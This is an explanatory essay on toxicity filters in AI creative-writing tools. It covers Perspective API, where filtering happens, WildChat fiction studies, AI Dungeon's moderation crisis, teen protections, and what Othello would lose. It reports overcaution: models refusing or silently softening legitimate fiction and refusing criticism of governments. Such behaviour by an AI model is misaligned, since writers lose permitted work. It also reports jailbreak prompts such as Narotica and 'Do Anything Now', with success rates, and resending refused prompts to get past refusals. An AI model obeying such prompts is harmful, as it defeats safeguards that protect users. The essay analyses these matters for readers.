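# Should AI Systems for Creative Writing Filter Toxic Content?

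## How a toxicity filter works and how it meets fiction

Language models are programs that learn patterns from very large collections of text and then produce new text. Many people use them, usually through a chatbot, to write stories, scripts, jokes and poems. The companies that build them also train and monitor them to avoid sexual, abusive and violent writing. This causes trouble because much literature is sexual, abusive or violent. Some people want the tools to filter such text by default, while others would leave the choice to the writer. There are also arguments for judging each scene by its context and for letting adults switch the restrictions off.

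A novelist writing about a divorce might ask a chatbot for the scene where the couple finally argue in the kitchen, with insults, old grievances and a threat that the husband will regret by morning. Sometimes the model declines to write the scene, which is known as a refusal. Sometimes it softens the scene instead, toning the content down or adding a moral without saying so, and the couple calmly name their feelings and agree to see a counsellor. The novelist may mistake softening for weak writing, whereas a refusal at least tells her that something stood in the way.

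A filter is any step that removes, blocks or discourages text because of its content. Several such steps may have shaped that kitchen scene before she read it. Many of them use a measure that came from a tool unrelated to novels.

### A measure made for comment threads

In 2017 Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, released Perspective, a free service that scored comments from 0 to 1 for "toxicity". Jigsaw built it with Google's Counter Abuse Technology team to help people hold better discussions online. The *New York Times* and Vox Media built it into their comment systems, and at its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, according to *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026), a review of 241 research papers that used or studied the tool.

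Perspective learned from comments on Wikipedia and on news sites, and its definition of toxicity suits that origin: a comment is toxic if it shows rudeness, disrespect or a lack of reason and is "likely to make people leave a discussion". Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, used it to test how easily language models drift into abuse, and they listed the eight scores that it offered at the time. Besides toxicity there was severe toxicity, for very hateful or aggressive comments. Insult, profanity and threat mean roughly what they mean in ordinary speech. An identity attack is a hateful comment about who someone is. Sexual content covers sexual acts, body parts and lewdness, and flirtation covers pickup lines, compliments on someone's appearance and innuendo. (Hartmann and colleagues count six scores in 2026, and their list names neither sexual content nor flirtation.)

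A pickup line is a nuisance in a thread about local taxes, but it may be how a romance begins, and a thriller needs threats. Perspective cannot distinguish these settings. It reads only the first 501 characters, and Hartmann and colleagues point out that it scores a sentence or short text without a speaker, target or surrounding conversation, so the same words get the same score everywhere. Much of a novel's meaning depends on this missing context, including who is speaking, whether the book takes his side and what happens to him later.

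The definition also fits fiction badly. A rude comment can drive a real person out of a discussion, but when a character storms out of a play, the audience stays to see what happens. Even in real online discussions, toxic comments may not drive people away. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's social media feeds reduced the time they spent there. They also found that Perspective's published definition requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, while the instructions for the people who labelled its training comments accepted either.

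Gehman and colleagues rated the toxicity of 100,000 random sentences from a collection of about 7,000 books, and 9.1% scored 0.5 or higher, their threshold for "toxic". In two large collections of web pages, 2.1% and 4.3% of documents reached that threshold. The comparison is rough because it sets single sentences against whole documents, but the gap is large. In one quarrel from the books, which scored 0.98, a man named Carlos bellows at another that he will never recognize him, and calls him a mutt and the runt of a whore's litter. This is close to what the novelist with the kitchen scene was asking for. Another passage scored 0.84 although it contains no insults. Its narrator describes the savage, sexual look that a woman sees in a man's eyes.

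Perspective is still running in December 2026, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the last day of service and offers no help with moving to another tool. Perspective's standard will remain in use after the shutdown because Jigsaw also released its comment data. One public competition used about two million comments from a platform called Civil Comments. Other developers have trained their own classifiers on such data, including Detoxify, a free program that appears repeatedly in research on language models.

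### What a threshold does

A toxicity score has no effect until someone picks a threshold, the number above which the system flags a text. Suppose a classifier gives 0.72 to a line that a character shouts, "Get out, you lying pig, or I'll put you through that door," and 0.15 to a much quieter one, "I know which bus your daughter takes home." Both scores are invented, as is everything else in the table.

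| Text and use | Invented score | Threshold at 0.5 | Threshold at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shouted line, in a novel | 0.72 | Flagged: a false positive | Passes, rightly |
| The shouted line, in a message a man wants to send to his wife | 0.72 | Flagged, rightly | Passes: a miss |
| The sentence about the bus, in a message to a real neighbour | 0.15 | Passes: a miss | Passes: a miss |

A false positive is acceptable text that a filter flags. Raising the threshold to 0.8 lets the novel through, but also the abusive message. No threshold can separate the two, because their text is identical and so they get the same score. Lowering the threshold enough to catch the sentence about the bus would mean flagging nearly everything, including many harmless sentences about buses. The numbers are invented, but they follow a real pattern. Gehman and colleagues warn that toxicity detectors rely too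 heavily on swearwords and slurs, and Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective systematically misses hatred that depends on background knowledge.

Researchers set very different thresholds. Gehman and colleagues used 0.5 with Perspective. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a study of about a million ChatGPT conversations, used 0.1 with Detoxify after some initial experiments. The tools score on different scales, so the two thresholds can't be compared directly, but neither is based on a principle about what people should be able to read or write. Hartmann and colleagues found that researchers usually chose a new threshold for each study without documenting the decision.

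Researchers disagree on what a toxicity score means. Gehman and colleagues read it as the probability that a text is toxic. Hartmann and colleagues object that Jigsaw adjusted the scores on a set of comments that was half toxic and half harmless, a mix that no real comment section has. Collections of novels don't have that mix either.

The same text's toxicity score can also change over time. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) ran the prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts* through Perspective again in February 2023. The tool scored 11,676 of them above 0.5, down from 21,744 in 2020. The prompts were unchanged, but Jigsaw had retrained the model in the meantime. Scores for threat and severe toxicity shifted most. A scene that passes a filter this year may fail next year, even if the threshold stays the same.

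### Four places where filtering happens

Developers can start filtering before a model exists, by choosing its training data. A model tends to write poorly about whatever it rarely saw in training. For *Apertus* (2025), an open multilingual model, developers scored web documents for several kinds of bias and for violence and abuse, then dropped the highest-scoring 5% in each language, however mild or severe those documents were. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a training collection of public-domain and openly licensed text, was filtered with two classifiers trained on Jigsaw's toxic-comment data, so judgements about comment threads help decide what a general-purpose model learns from.

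Toxicity filters are also used for models meant specifically for fiction. For *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), researchers selected 150 books from BookCorpus and from Project Gutenberg, a free library made up mostly of older books. They cut the books into passages of up to 800 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and ran Detoxify, a classifier for comments, over the BookCorpus passages but not the Gutenberg ones. They removed any passage that scored above 0.2 for explicit content, or above 0.6 for obscene or toxic content. The filter could therefore remove a stabbing from a BookCorpus novel but not from a Victorian novel in the Gutenberg set.

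How much these filters remove depends heavily on their type. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) compared a range of filters and found that each classifier removed less than 1% of sentences. "Quality" filters, which keep text that resembles a reference collection, removed far more but were much worse at picking out harmful text. One removed 45% of all sentences yet left in 69.3% of those that other filters had marked as harmful. There is also evidence that removing toxic text from training data can be counterproductive. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), researchers mixed posts from 4chan, a notoriously abusive forum, into clean web text. The raw models became more toxic as the share of 4chan posts rose, but once the researchers steered the models away from toxicity, adding 4chan posts made them less toxic, up to a certain share. A plausible explanation is that a model needs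 examples of abuse to learn to avoid it, and presumably it also needs them to write a convincing bully.

The next stage, alignment training, teaches the model which replies people prefer or written rules call for. According to Zhao and colleagues, developers usually train the model first on examples of good responses and then, often, on people's preferences between alternative replies. This process may involve no score or threshold. If the preferred replies are courteous, the model becomes more likely to write courteously, and this can affect how it writes the kitchen scene. Refusals and softening mostly begin at this stage. The result can change abruptly. In the WildChat conversations from spring 2023, the share of toxic replies was higher than the share of toxic user messages, but it dropped sharply after June. Zhao and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to OpenAI's June 27 update to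 its models.

Preference data can also shape stories in unintended ways. Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four current models and found that eleven words turned up in 88.3% of them, including the names Elias and Mara and words for lighthouses and clockmakers. These words are uncommon in published literature and early training text, but they appear in preference data that all the current models have probably used. Lighthouse stories are rare even in that later training data, where many of the stories contain copyrighted characters or adult content. The study examined how similar the models' stories were and did not test toxicity filters, but it does show that a model trained on data containing adult stories won't necessarily write like them by default.

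A moderation classifier is a program, separate from the model, that scores the user's prompt, the finished reply or both in categories such as violence and sexual content. It flags anything above a threshold, and the service can then block the text or warn the user. Zhao and colleagues ran two such tools, Detoxify and OpenAI's own moderation service, on every message in their collection. Detoxify flagged 8.12% of user messages and OpenAI's tool flagged 6.05%, but both tools flagged only 3.73%, just over a third of all the messages flagged by either. The researchers checked the disputed messages by hand, judged most of them toxic, and concluded that it helps to run several tools at once. That is reasonable for catching more toxic messages, but it helps novelists less, because the researchers did not consider whether a toxic message was part of a story. A sex scene is correctly flagged as sexual,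 and sexual content made up 88.51% of the user messages that OpenAI's tool flagged.

Finally, companies write rules for what their models may depict, meaning show in a work without endorsing it or helping anyone to do it. A developer who builds a writing app on another company's model can add system instructions, which the model receives before the user's words. Some users write prompts to get around these restrictions. Zhao and colleagues found seven widely copied "jailbreak" prompts of this kind. The most common, called Narotica, appeared 3,903 times from 211 users. A classifier flagged the reply in 61.82% of cases, which the researchers counted as success. The success rate for the better-known "Do Anything Now" prompt was 15.83%.

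The novelist can't easily tell which step spoiled her scene, though the possible remedies depend on it. A company can raise a threshold or rewrite an instruction in an afternoon, and can do so for only some users. The effects of alignment training and data choice are built into the model itself, so undoing them takes more training.

### How much of the writing this affects

Companies publish little about how people use chatbots for fiction, so the best public evidence comes from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. To build it, Zhao and colleagues put two free chatbots online, one running GPT-3.5 and the other GPT-4, that people could use without an account. They asked users to let researchers publish their conversations. The first full release covers April 2023 to the end of April 2024, and a later one is more than four times as large. Two studies from 2026 searched these logs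 for fiction.

For *AI Fiction in the Wild*, Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) started with the 573,453 English conversations in the first release and excluded some that were very unlikely to be fiction. They then used a language model to classify whether the user was asking for fiction, based on the opening exchanges of each remaining conversation. They defined fiction broadly, to include roleplay and "what if" questions about a television character. To check the model, they labelled 300 conversations by hand. The model was right 97% of the time when it labelled something fiction, and it found 94% of the fiction that the researchers had found. It found only 69% of the sexually explicit material, so the study's figure for erotica is probably too low.

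In *The Garden of Forking Prompts*, Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues (2026) used the larger release and counted single prompts instead of whole conversations. They kept English prompts of at least 20 words, then used one model to identify story requests and another to label the explicit ones, a category that included fetish material and body humour. On a hand-labelled sample of 100 prompts, the first model found every story request, but 22% of the prompts it identified were not story requests.

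| | Gupta and colleagues | Deshmukh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Texts examined | 573,453 conversations | 2,560,447 prompts |
| Fiction or story requests | 195,271 (34%) | 275,635 (10.8%) |
| Explicit, among fiction | 27% | 43.5% |
| Explicit, among everything | 10% | 8.5% |
| Toxic label, among fiction | 35% | 67.9% |
| Toxic label, among everything | 17% | 33.7% |

The two studies share two authors and one source of logs, so they hardly count as independent. Both found that fiction is far more explicit, and far more often labelled toxic, than the rest of what people type into a chatbot. Gupta and colleagues found 57,724 explicit conversations, of which 52,231, or about nine in ten, were fiction. A filter against sexual text on this service would therefore have acted mostly on stories. Fan fiction, which borrows characters from existing books, games or shows, made up 49% of the fiction.

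Figures from Deshmukh and colleagues imply that about half of the story prompts labeled toxic contained nothing sexually explicit. Some of those must be violent or abusive scenes. Others may have been labeled toxic because the classifier was oversensitive, or because of another message in the same conversation, since Gupta and colleagues note that one flagged message is enough to mark a whole conversation as toxic.

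All these shares are much too high to apply to the public. Just 2% of the users who asked for fiction account for more than 80% of the fiction conversations. One person started nearly the same fan story thousands of times over several months. When Gupta and colleagues counted only one conversation per user, the share of fiction fell from 34% to 7.1%. A free service without accounts may also attract people who want to write things they would rather not put their name to. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 6.05% of user messages in WildChat, compared with 3.08% in a sample from another large public collection and 0.16% in a third. The logs are good evidence of substantial demand for explicit and violent fiction, but poor evidence of how large a part of ordinary use it is.

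Deshmukh and colleagues used a classifier to detect refusals and found that the models refused about 23% of explicit prompts and 1.9% of the others. After a refusal, people often sent the same text again, and for the average user this worked about 36% of the time. Resending worked far more often in a new conversation than in the old one (28% against 7%, among users who tried both).

The 1.9% refusal rate covers every request that was not explicit, including those for gentle bedtime stories, so the rate for violent quarrels may well be higher. It still suggests that a writer who wants a fight with no sex in it will seldom be refused outright. If something goes wrong with her kitchen scene, it was more likely softened than refused, and a count of refusals records a softened scene as a fulfilled request.

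## The case for filtering by default

People who favour filtering by default think that a chatbot should give unknown users a restrained version first and require a further step for rougher material. Not all of them want to ban sexual or violent fiction. They include companies that build the models, child-safety organisations, and some researchers who think that current filters block too much fiction.

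In a study described by the University of Chicago, Lan Gao, Oscar Chen, Rachel Lee and colleagues read the policies of 14 generative AI tools and more than a thousand Reddit posts about moderation. Fiction writers complained that tools blocked violence in historical and fantasy stories, and one user was so afraid of "arbitrary warnings" that they stopped using the tool. The researchers still want filters, but with clearer rules and, where possible, warnings instead of blocks. Marshini Chetty, one of the team, says companies "have had to put guardrails in place" against malicious content.

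### Abuse that nobody asked for

A model continues a text in ways its training data makes likely, and text from the web includes a good deal of abuse. Without a filter, a harmless request can end in a slur. Gehman and colleagues built *RealToxicityPrompts* to measure how often this happens. They took 100,000 sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, with 25,000 from each quarter of the toxicity scale, and cut each sentence in half. A model received the first half as a prompt and wrote 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens each. Perspective scored the continuations for toxicity.

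Gehman and colleagues tested five models. Half of the harmless prompts led GPT-3, the strongest of them, to produce at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts. For the other models, the share ranged from 44% to 60%. With toxic prompts, the range was 82% to 90%.

If every continuation carried the same risk of being toxic, a risk of under 3% would be enough to produce that figure, so it doesn't mean that half of GPT-3's continuations were toxic. At that rate, a single writer would occasionally see toxic text, but a company answering millions of requests would produce it throughout the day.

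Some harmless prompts led every model to produce toxic text, and these prompts often contained an opening quotation mark, where someone is about to speak. When the models wrote without a prompt, GPT-1, which was trained on books, reached high toxicity scores in fewer attempts than the others. Some of the text that the test counted as a malfunction may be ordinary dialogue of the kind found in novels.

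The remedies available in 2020 were weak. Banning a list of swearwords lowered GPT-2's toxicity rate on harmless prompts from 48% to 43%. Further training on non-toxic text lowered it to 23%. Steering the model with a classifier as it wrote did best, at 17%, but this method was so slow that it was tested on only 10 continuations per prompt, which gave it fewer chances to produce toxic text.

Alignment training has since made a large difference. Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026) tested seven open models in *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*. They tested two of these both with and without training to follow instructions.

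| Model | Toxic replies, harmless prompts | Toxic replies, toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, raw | 20.3% | 98.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-trained | 2.6% | 62.8% |
| Mistral 7B, raw | 21.7% | 99.5% |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-trained | 4.7% | 79.3% |

The paper doesn't clearly explain how these percentages were calculated, so they can't be compared with the 2020 figures. The models are also small and several generations old. Still, the gap between the raw and trained versions is striking. Most people only use trained models, so they rarely see the problem that training solves.

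Later training can undo some of this improvement. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary chat models with versions trained further to reason step by step. On 1,200 toxic prompts, the average toxicity score rose from 17.7% to 41.9% when that training used worked examples. Adding an instruction to avoid toxic language lowered the score only to 40.9%. Training by reward did less damage, with a score of 31.4%. According to the paper, the published reports on Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 cover safety but not toxicity, so it is hard to tell how the systems most writers use would perform.

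All this is a good reason to want a model that doesn't produce abuse nobody requested, but a weaker reason to refuse to write the novelist's kitchen quarrel, because she asked for the insults. In practice, it is hard to prevent unrequested abuse without also limiting the requested kind. In the table, the training that nearly removed unrequested abuse also made the models less likely to answer toxic prompts with toxic text.

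### What happened to AI Dungeon

In December 2019, the Utah startup Latitude released AI Dungeon, a text game in which the player types an action and a language model writes what happens next. The game had over a million players within six weeks, according to Utah Business. In July 2020 it moved to OpenAI's GPT-3. OpenAI made most of its customers filter out profanity, hate speech and sexual content but exempted Latitude, as WIRED's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021) reports.

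The model produced sexual content that players had not requested. When some players tried to mount a dragon to travel, it continued the story using the sexual meaning of "mount". A reporter for Utah Business turned off the safe mode, played a princess trying to rescue a kingdom, and soon had a story too graphic to read at work. From the early months, players also noticed that the model sometimes wrote children into sexual scenes. Nick Walton, Latitude's chief executive, told the magazine that designers of ordinary games begin with nothing and program each possibility, whereas with AI "you start out with everything possible" and have to add limits.

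In spring 2021 OpenAI said that a new monitoring system had found players typing words that led the game to produce stories of sexual encounters involving children. According to AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*, however, Latitude noticed such stories among those that players had published, and contacted OpenAI itself. OpenAI then banned this content, and Latitude agreed with the ban. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that moderation decisions are sometimes difficult, "but not this one". Latitude could either build its own filter in a very short time or adopt OpenAI's, which also blocked sex and fantasy violence in general.

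Latitude built a filter and switched on a test version on April 26 without telling players. It flagged the phrase "8-year-old laptop". VICE's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica* describes a player's story about a ballerina with a twisted ankle, which the filter flagged just after a swearword. In another story, the same player was writing as a mother, and the filter blocked the model from mentioning her children, even when she hugged them goodbye before work. Players also posted scenes the filter should have caught but missed.

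Players were annoyed by the false positives but furious about the loss of privacy. Latitude said its staff would review flagged stories and, if a flag looked correct, might read the user's other stories. Players had assumed that nobody would read them. One player had used a security flaw to download several hundred thousand stories, and found sexually explicit words in 31% of a sample of 188,000. A survivor of child sexual abuse, who used the game to work through the experience, told VICE that it was like learning there had been "a hidden camera in the bedroom all along".

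An automatic system also banned players, some by mistake and others over passages the model had written. The model wrote those passages because there was unsafe material in the stories Latitude had used to train it and in OpenAI's underlying model. Then, in May, about 100 excerpts from players' stories appeared on 4chan. AI Dungeon's *Taskup Data Incident* traces them to a contractor labelling data for OpenAI's effort to detect sexual text about children. Latitude says it did not know that OpenAI had shared the stories.

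Latitude stopped staff from reading private stories in August 2021. That month it also announced an arrangement with OpenAI, quoted in Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study*. When a player's text triggered OpenAI's filter, the game would use Latitude's own slower models to respond instead of blocking the player. Latitude later changed its main supplier and apologised.

AI Dungeon's *How does content moderation work?* says that the company currently never flags, suspends or bans anyone over a private story. The model has one fixed limit, against content that promotes or glorifies the sexual exploitation of children, and no human reviews the cases where it applies. The game generates several replies at once, so that if one fails the filter, the player can get another. It offers three safety levels, Safe, Moderate and Mature, which correspond roughly to the film ratings PG, PG-13 and R.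 Safe is the default, and players can change it. AI Dungeon's *What are the AI Safety Settings?* explains that if the filter flags something by mistake, players can press a button and carry on.

Latitude still filters by default, even though it had the worst experience with filtering that any fiction service has made public. It now restricts what the model writes and no longer punishes players for the model's output. The episode is strong evidence that a story generator needs some limits, and equally strong evidence against rushed keyword filters and letting staff read private drafts.

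### Children at the same text box

A chatbot company sees only what a customer types, so unlike a bookseller, it can't see that the customer is nine years old. OpenAI claims more than a billion weekly users for ChatGPT, and 67% of 9- to 17-year-olds have used some AI chatbot, according to figures in *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), an assessment by the American child-safety group Common Sense Media.

When OpenAI can't tell whether a user is an adult, it gives them the under-18 version. Altman (2025) wrote in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, "If there is doubt, we'll play it safe". The under-18 version is meant to avoid flirting, even on request, and discussing suicide or self-harm, even in creative writing. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) puts teenagers' safety first "even when it may conflict with other goals". A commentary in Tech Policy Press welcomed the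 cautious default, while noting that OpenAI and its competitors were facing lawsuits.

A filter that is on by default doesn't rely on parents to switch it on. Common Sense Media has learned, mainly from social media, that parental controls don't help most families because people don't understand them or don't adopt them.

The best argument for restricting everyone is that separate versions for teenagers can miss the teenagers they are meant to protect. Common Sense Media's testers opened ChatGPT accounts as adults and used them over many days. None of the accounts switched to the teen version, even after a tester said that they were 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it. A child who gives a false birth date is therefore protected only by the rules for adults.

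Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, shows what a lightly filtered service can expose children to. Common Sense Media (2026) found that teenagers could easily reach Grok companions designed for erotic roleplay, and that the chatbot used sexually violent language even in its "Kids Mode". By contrast, ChatGPT consistently refused explicit sexual roleplay in the group's tests, which suggests that a narrow restriction can work, although the group rated ChatGPT an unacceptable risk for other reasons.

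A broad default filter is harder to defend. Read literally, OpenAI's rule on suicide in creative writing would stop a 17-year-old from getting help with a new last act for *Romeo and Juliet*. If a company applies its teen rules to adults whose age is in doubt, it restricts them in the same way.

### Stories made to order

Defenders of default filtering also reject the comparison with books. An author finishes a novel before anyone buys it, an editor has usually read it, and every reader gets the same text. A model writes each passage for one person in response to what they just typed, and the story can continue as long as they like. Common Sense Media objects to Grok's companions partly because they combine explicit roleplay with game-like mechanics, which books lack.

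OpenAI's rules for teenagers reflect this difference by prohibiting first-person sexual or violent roleplay, even if nothing in it is graphic. The concern is the user's participation in the scene, and a toxicity filter would miss much of this roleplay because the wording may be mild.

Yet some players valued AI Dungeon for the same feature. The abuse survivor who spoke to VICE called the game an excellent therapeutic tool because a player could pause or edit a scene at will. The argument has some force against an erotic roleplay that continues every night for months, but almost none against a novelist who wants two pages of quarrel to cut down and send to an editor. A few heavy users produced most of the fiction in WildChat, so a default aimed at very long or repeated sessions would not affect most writers.

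### Real people, targeted groups and false fiction

Some stories can harm real people. A boy can ask for a degrading sex scene about a girl in his class, and calling it fiction won't help her when he passes it round. After the AI Dungeon leak, Latitude concluded that a player might have entered real names and locations into an adventure. This risk is a sound reason for caution, but software can only partly address it, because a filter can include a list of celebrities but can't determine whether a schoolgirl called Emma exists.

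Minority groups can be targets too. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) reports a stress test of four open models that had already had alignment training, using prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of statements about minority groups. Between 34% and 40% of the replies were toxic. Kini and colleagues found that reasoning training with worked examples had mixed effects on stereotyping. The models gave stereotyped replies more often to prompts that encouraged bias in general (6.9%, up from 1.8%), but less often to prompts that encouraged bias against a particular group (19.9%, down from 26.6%).

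A toxicity filter is a poor defence in creative writing. Gehman and colleagues warn that detectors overestimate toxicity in African American English and in sentences that merely mention a minority identity, such as "I'm a gay man". Using Perspective, one such detector, to choose training data could therefore remove writing by Black authors. A filter could also block the racist dialogue that a novel about racism needs.

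The last argument for filtering is that someone can ask for dangerous instructions in the form of a story and then use them in real life. CDO Magazine reports that OpenAI's limits for teenagers apply even when the user calls a request fictional or hypothetical. For adults, Altman wants the model to withhold suicide instructions by default but to help with a story that depicts a suicide. That distinction is sensible. The argument justifies checking whether a passage would work as instructions outside the story, but not removing insults, sex, or a murder that nobody could copy from the page.

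### Adults who object and users who leave

One objection is that a default filter for everyone treats adults as children. Altman made a similar point in October 2025, when OpenAI's plan to allow erotica for adults caused an outcry. He replied that the company was "not the elected moral police of the world", according to Fortune (2025).

Some critics answer that adults need protection too. Elgan (2026), in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, calls the teen version an admission that OpenAI knowingly gives adults harmful features it could switch off. This argument is persuasive for a chatbot that pretends to have feelings for its user, but much less so for a murder scene an adult has requested.

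A better answer is that a default isn't a ban if people can change it. Altman's example is flirtation, which the model should mostly avoid until an adult asks for it. AI Dungeon lets players change the setting themselves. But the objection still applies to erotica on ChatGPT, which adults have no way to turn on. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the planned adult mode still had no launch date after repeated delays. Where adults can leave the under-18 version by proving their age, they may have to show an identity document, which Altman concedes is a "privacy compromise".

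The other objection is that determined users will go to unfiltered models, so a filter restricts only law-abiding users. People do leave. NovelAI was a new competitor using an open model outside OpenAI's control. Within days of Latitude's first announcement about the filter, NovelAI's chat server grew from zero to more than 6,000 members, before the company had released even a test version.

Defenders can accept this and keep most of their case. The child with a false birth date and the player on the dragon weren't looking for sexual text and won't go hunting for a service that provides it, so a default filter protects them whatever other people do. A filter at one company may do little more than delay someone determined to get sexual stories about children, or working instructions for something dangerous. The company still has a reason to use it, because otherwise its own model would write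 the material.

This objection applies more to bad filters than to filtering itself. The angry players who talked to WIRED and VICE mostly accepted that Latitude had to police some content, but they objected to false flags and to strangers reading their drafts. A clumsy filter can drive such players to services that lack even the limits they were willing to accept.

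## The case for leaving the choice to the writer

Other people think a writing tool should, by default, produce the insults, sex or violence that a writer asks for and let the writer decide what to keep. Such a tool could still have limits, and most of AI Dungeon's angry players weren't asking to remove them all.

The argument for leaving the choice to the writer starts from how stories work. A plot moves because one character wants something and another is in the way, and people who badly want something often behave badly. If a novelist needs a couple to quarrel and a filtered system has them calmly agree to see a counsellor, she loses the scene and probably the chapter that was meant to follow from it.

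Depicting cruelty is also different from approving of it. A bully may get the best lines in a scene and still seem contemptible by the end of the book, which nobody could tell from the scene alone. Courts faced the same problem in obscenity trials, when they had to decide whether to judge a passage or the whole book.

Many writers draft freely and cut later, so they would rather have too much on the page than too little. A comedian who took part in *A Robot Walks into a Bar* (Mirowski, Mathewson and colleagues, 2024) said that "a writer is going to moderate themselves", and that anyone who dislikes the bad stuff an AI writes won't use it. Another comedian accepted that filters might be necessary but wanted to set them "at the performers' end".

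### What *Othello* would lose

Shakespeare's *Othello* is a useful test of these claims because it contains flirtation, racist abuse and murder. Othello, a Black general serving Venice, has secretly married Desdemona, a senator's daughter. His ensign Iago, angry that Othello promoted Cassio over him, persuades Othello that Desdemona is sleeping with Cassio. Othello kills her, learns the truth and kills himself. Suppose Shakespeare had drafted the play with a chatbot that removed one kind of content at a time.

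It might begin with the flirtation. When Desdemona lands in Cyprus, Cassio praises her extravagantly and takes her hand. He also kisses Iago's wife, Emilia, and tells Iago this is just good manners. Iago, watching, says to himself that he will catch Cassio with "as little a web as this". Soon afterwards he tells Roderigo, a rich fool who wants Desdemona, that the hand-holding was lechery. Roderigo correctly replies that it was only courtesy.

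Without these courtesies, Iago has much less to work with. Later in the play, Cassio asks Desdemona to help him get his post back, then hurries off when he sees Othello coming, and Iago mutters that he doesn't like the look of it. The remark works because Cassio is the sort of man who charms other men's wives. If he were merely a polite officer, Othello would seem a fool for listening. The play would also lose much of its meaning, since it shows how a husband who starts looking for proof comes to see it in an innocent gesture, and the audience has to see the gesture first to know that it was innocent.

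The insults come in the opening scene, where Iago and Roderigo shout up at the window of Desdemona's father in the middle of the night. "An old black ram / Is tupping your white ewe," Iago tells him. Cutting the insults would hurt Iago's character more than the plot, since a polite announcement of the marriage would probably still get the father out of bed. Iago is foul in the street and respectful to Othello's face in the next scene. If he were civil in both, he would be little more than an officer disappointed at being passed over for promotion.

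Othello's character depends on the insults too. The audience hears him abused for a whole scene before he appears, and then meets a composed man who stops a street fight with a single sentence. Later, when he believes Iago's story, Othello repeats the abuse himself, describing a ruined reputation as "begrimed and black / As mine own face". He has begun to think of himself as his enemies do, and without their taunts the audience would see only another jealous husband.

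Finally, the chatbot might remove Desdemona's murder. The result would be rather like Shakespeare's earlier play *Much Ado About Nothing*, a comedy in which a villain convinces a young soldier that his bride is unfaithful. The soldier shames her at the altar, but the truth comes out and the couple marry. In *Othello*, the truth comes out because of the killing. Emilia finds Desdemona dying, works out what her own husband, Iago, has done and says so, although he kills her for it. If Desdemona lived, Iago's plot would be a misunderstanding that one honest conversation could clear up.

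The chatbot could keep the murder but move it offstage, as Greek tragedians usually did. The plot would still make sense, but the audience would no longer watch a man they admired kill an innocent woman while he believes he is doing justice. Before the killing, he gives a tender speech comparing her life to the flame of the light he is carrying. It contains hardly a rude word, so a filter that looked for insults would let it through.

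Removing only swearwords from a work does little damage compared with removing a villain. The 1622 edition of *Othello* contains about fifty oaths, such as "Zounds" and "'Sblood", that are missing from the collected edition of 1623, probably because a 1606 law had banned actors from using God's name in jest. Few playgoers would notice the difference.

*Othello* shows that the value of a nasty passage may depend on something that happens three acts later, which neither a filter nor a writer on her first draft can predict. It may be an unfair standard for chatbots, since it is one of the greatest plays in English. Plenty of violent scenes add nothing to their stories, and *Othello* can't show that the next one will be any better.

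### Satire, love poems and testimony

In *A Modest Proposal* (1729), Jonathan Swift's narrator recommends that poor Irish families sell their babies as food, and he includes calculations and cooking advice. He never says he is joking. The satire attacks Ireland's landlords, who, the narrator remarks, have already "devoured most of the parents", and a model that added a sentence saying that eating children is wrong would ruin that attack.

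A roast, in which people insult a guest of honour who has agreed to it, depends even more clearly on insults. *The Flyting of Dunbar and Kennedy*, a Scots poem from about 1500, consists entirely of two poets insulting each other's looks, ancestry and verse, probably to entertain the royal court.

Satirists may also find some targets harder to mock with AI than others. According to PBS's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech*, a study by Meta's Oversight Board found major AI systems more likely to refuse to criticise restrictive leaders or governments. The finding covers criticism in general, but a satirist who wants to mock a dictator could meet the same refusals.

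Love poetry often depends on desire that a general-purpose assistant avoids. In "To His Mistress Going to Bed", John Donne urges a woman to undress one item at a time and asks her to "license" his roving hands. Licensers kept the poem out of the first collection of his verse in 1633. *Un-Straightening Generative AI* (Taylor, DeVrio and colleagues, 2025) describes a man who had a similar experience when he tried to write homoerotic poems with GPT-4. He said the model sounded like "the most closeted poet I've ever read". When he asked it to be more explicit, it refused. He then tried asking for a poem in the style of W. H. Auden, who was gay.

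In testimony about war or abuse, the horrible detail may be the whole argument. Wilfred Owen's "Dulce et Decorum Est" describes a soldier choking to death on gas in the First World War. Owen ends by telling the reader that anyone who saw and heard this would stop teaching children that it is sweet to die for one's country. If a model left out the blood in the man's lungs, the reader would have no reason to accept that conclusion.

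### Bowdler and the Hays Code

People have already tried cutting *Othello*. In 1807 Henrietta Bowdler anonymously published *The Family Shakespeare*, a version of twenty plays that families could read aloud. Most of what she removed was sexual or Roman Catholic material, according to Senate House Library's *The Family Shakespeare*. Her brother Thomas put his own name to the complete edition of 1818. EBSCO suggests in a reference article that he wanted to protect her from people who would judge a woman for working so closely with such passages.

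The blogger Simanaitis (2024) quotes two of the changes to *Othello*. One removed the line about the ram and the ewe. The other replaced Iago's announcement that Desdemona and the Moor are "making the beast with two backs" with "Your daughter and the Moor are now together", which may not refer to sex at all.

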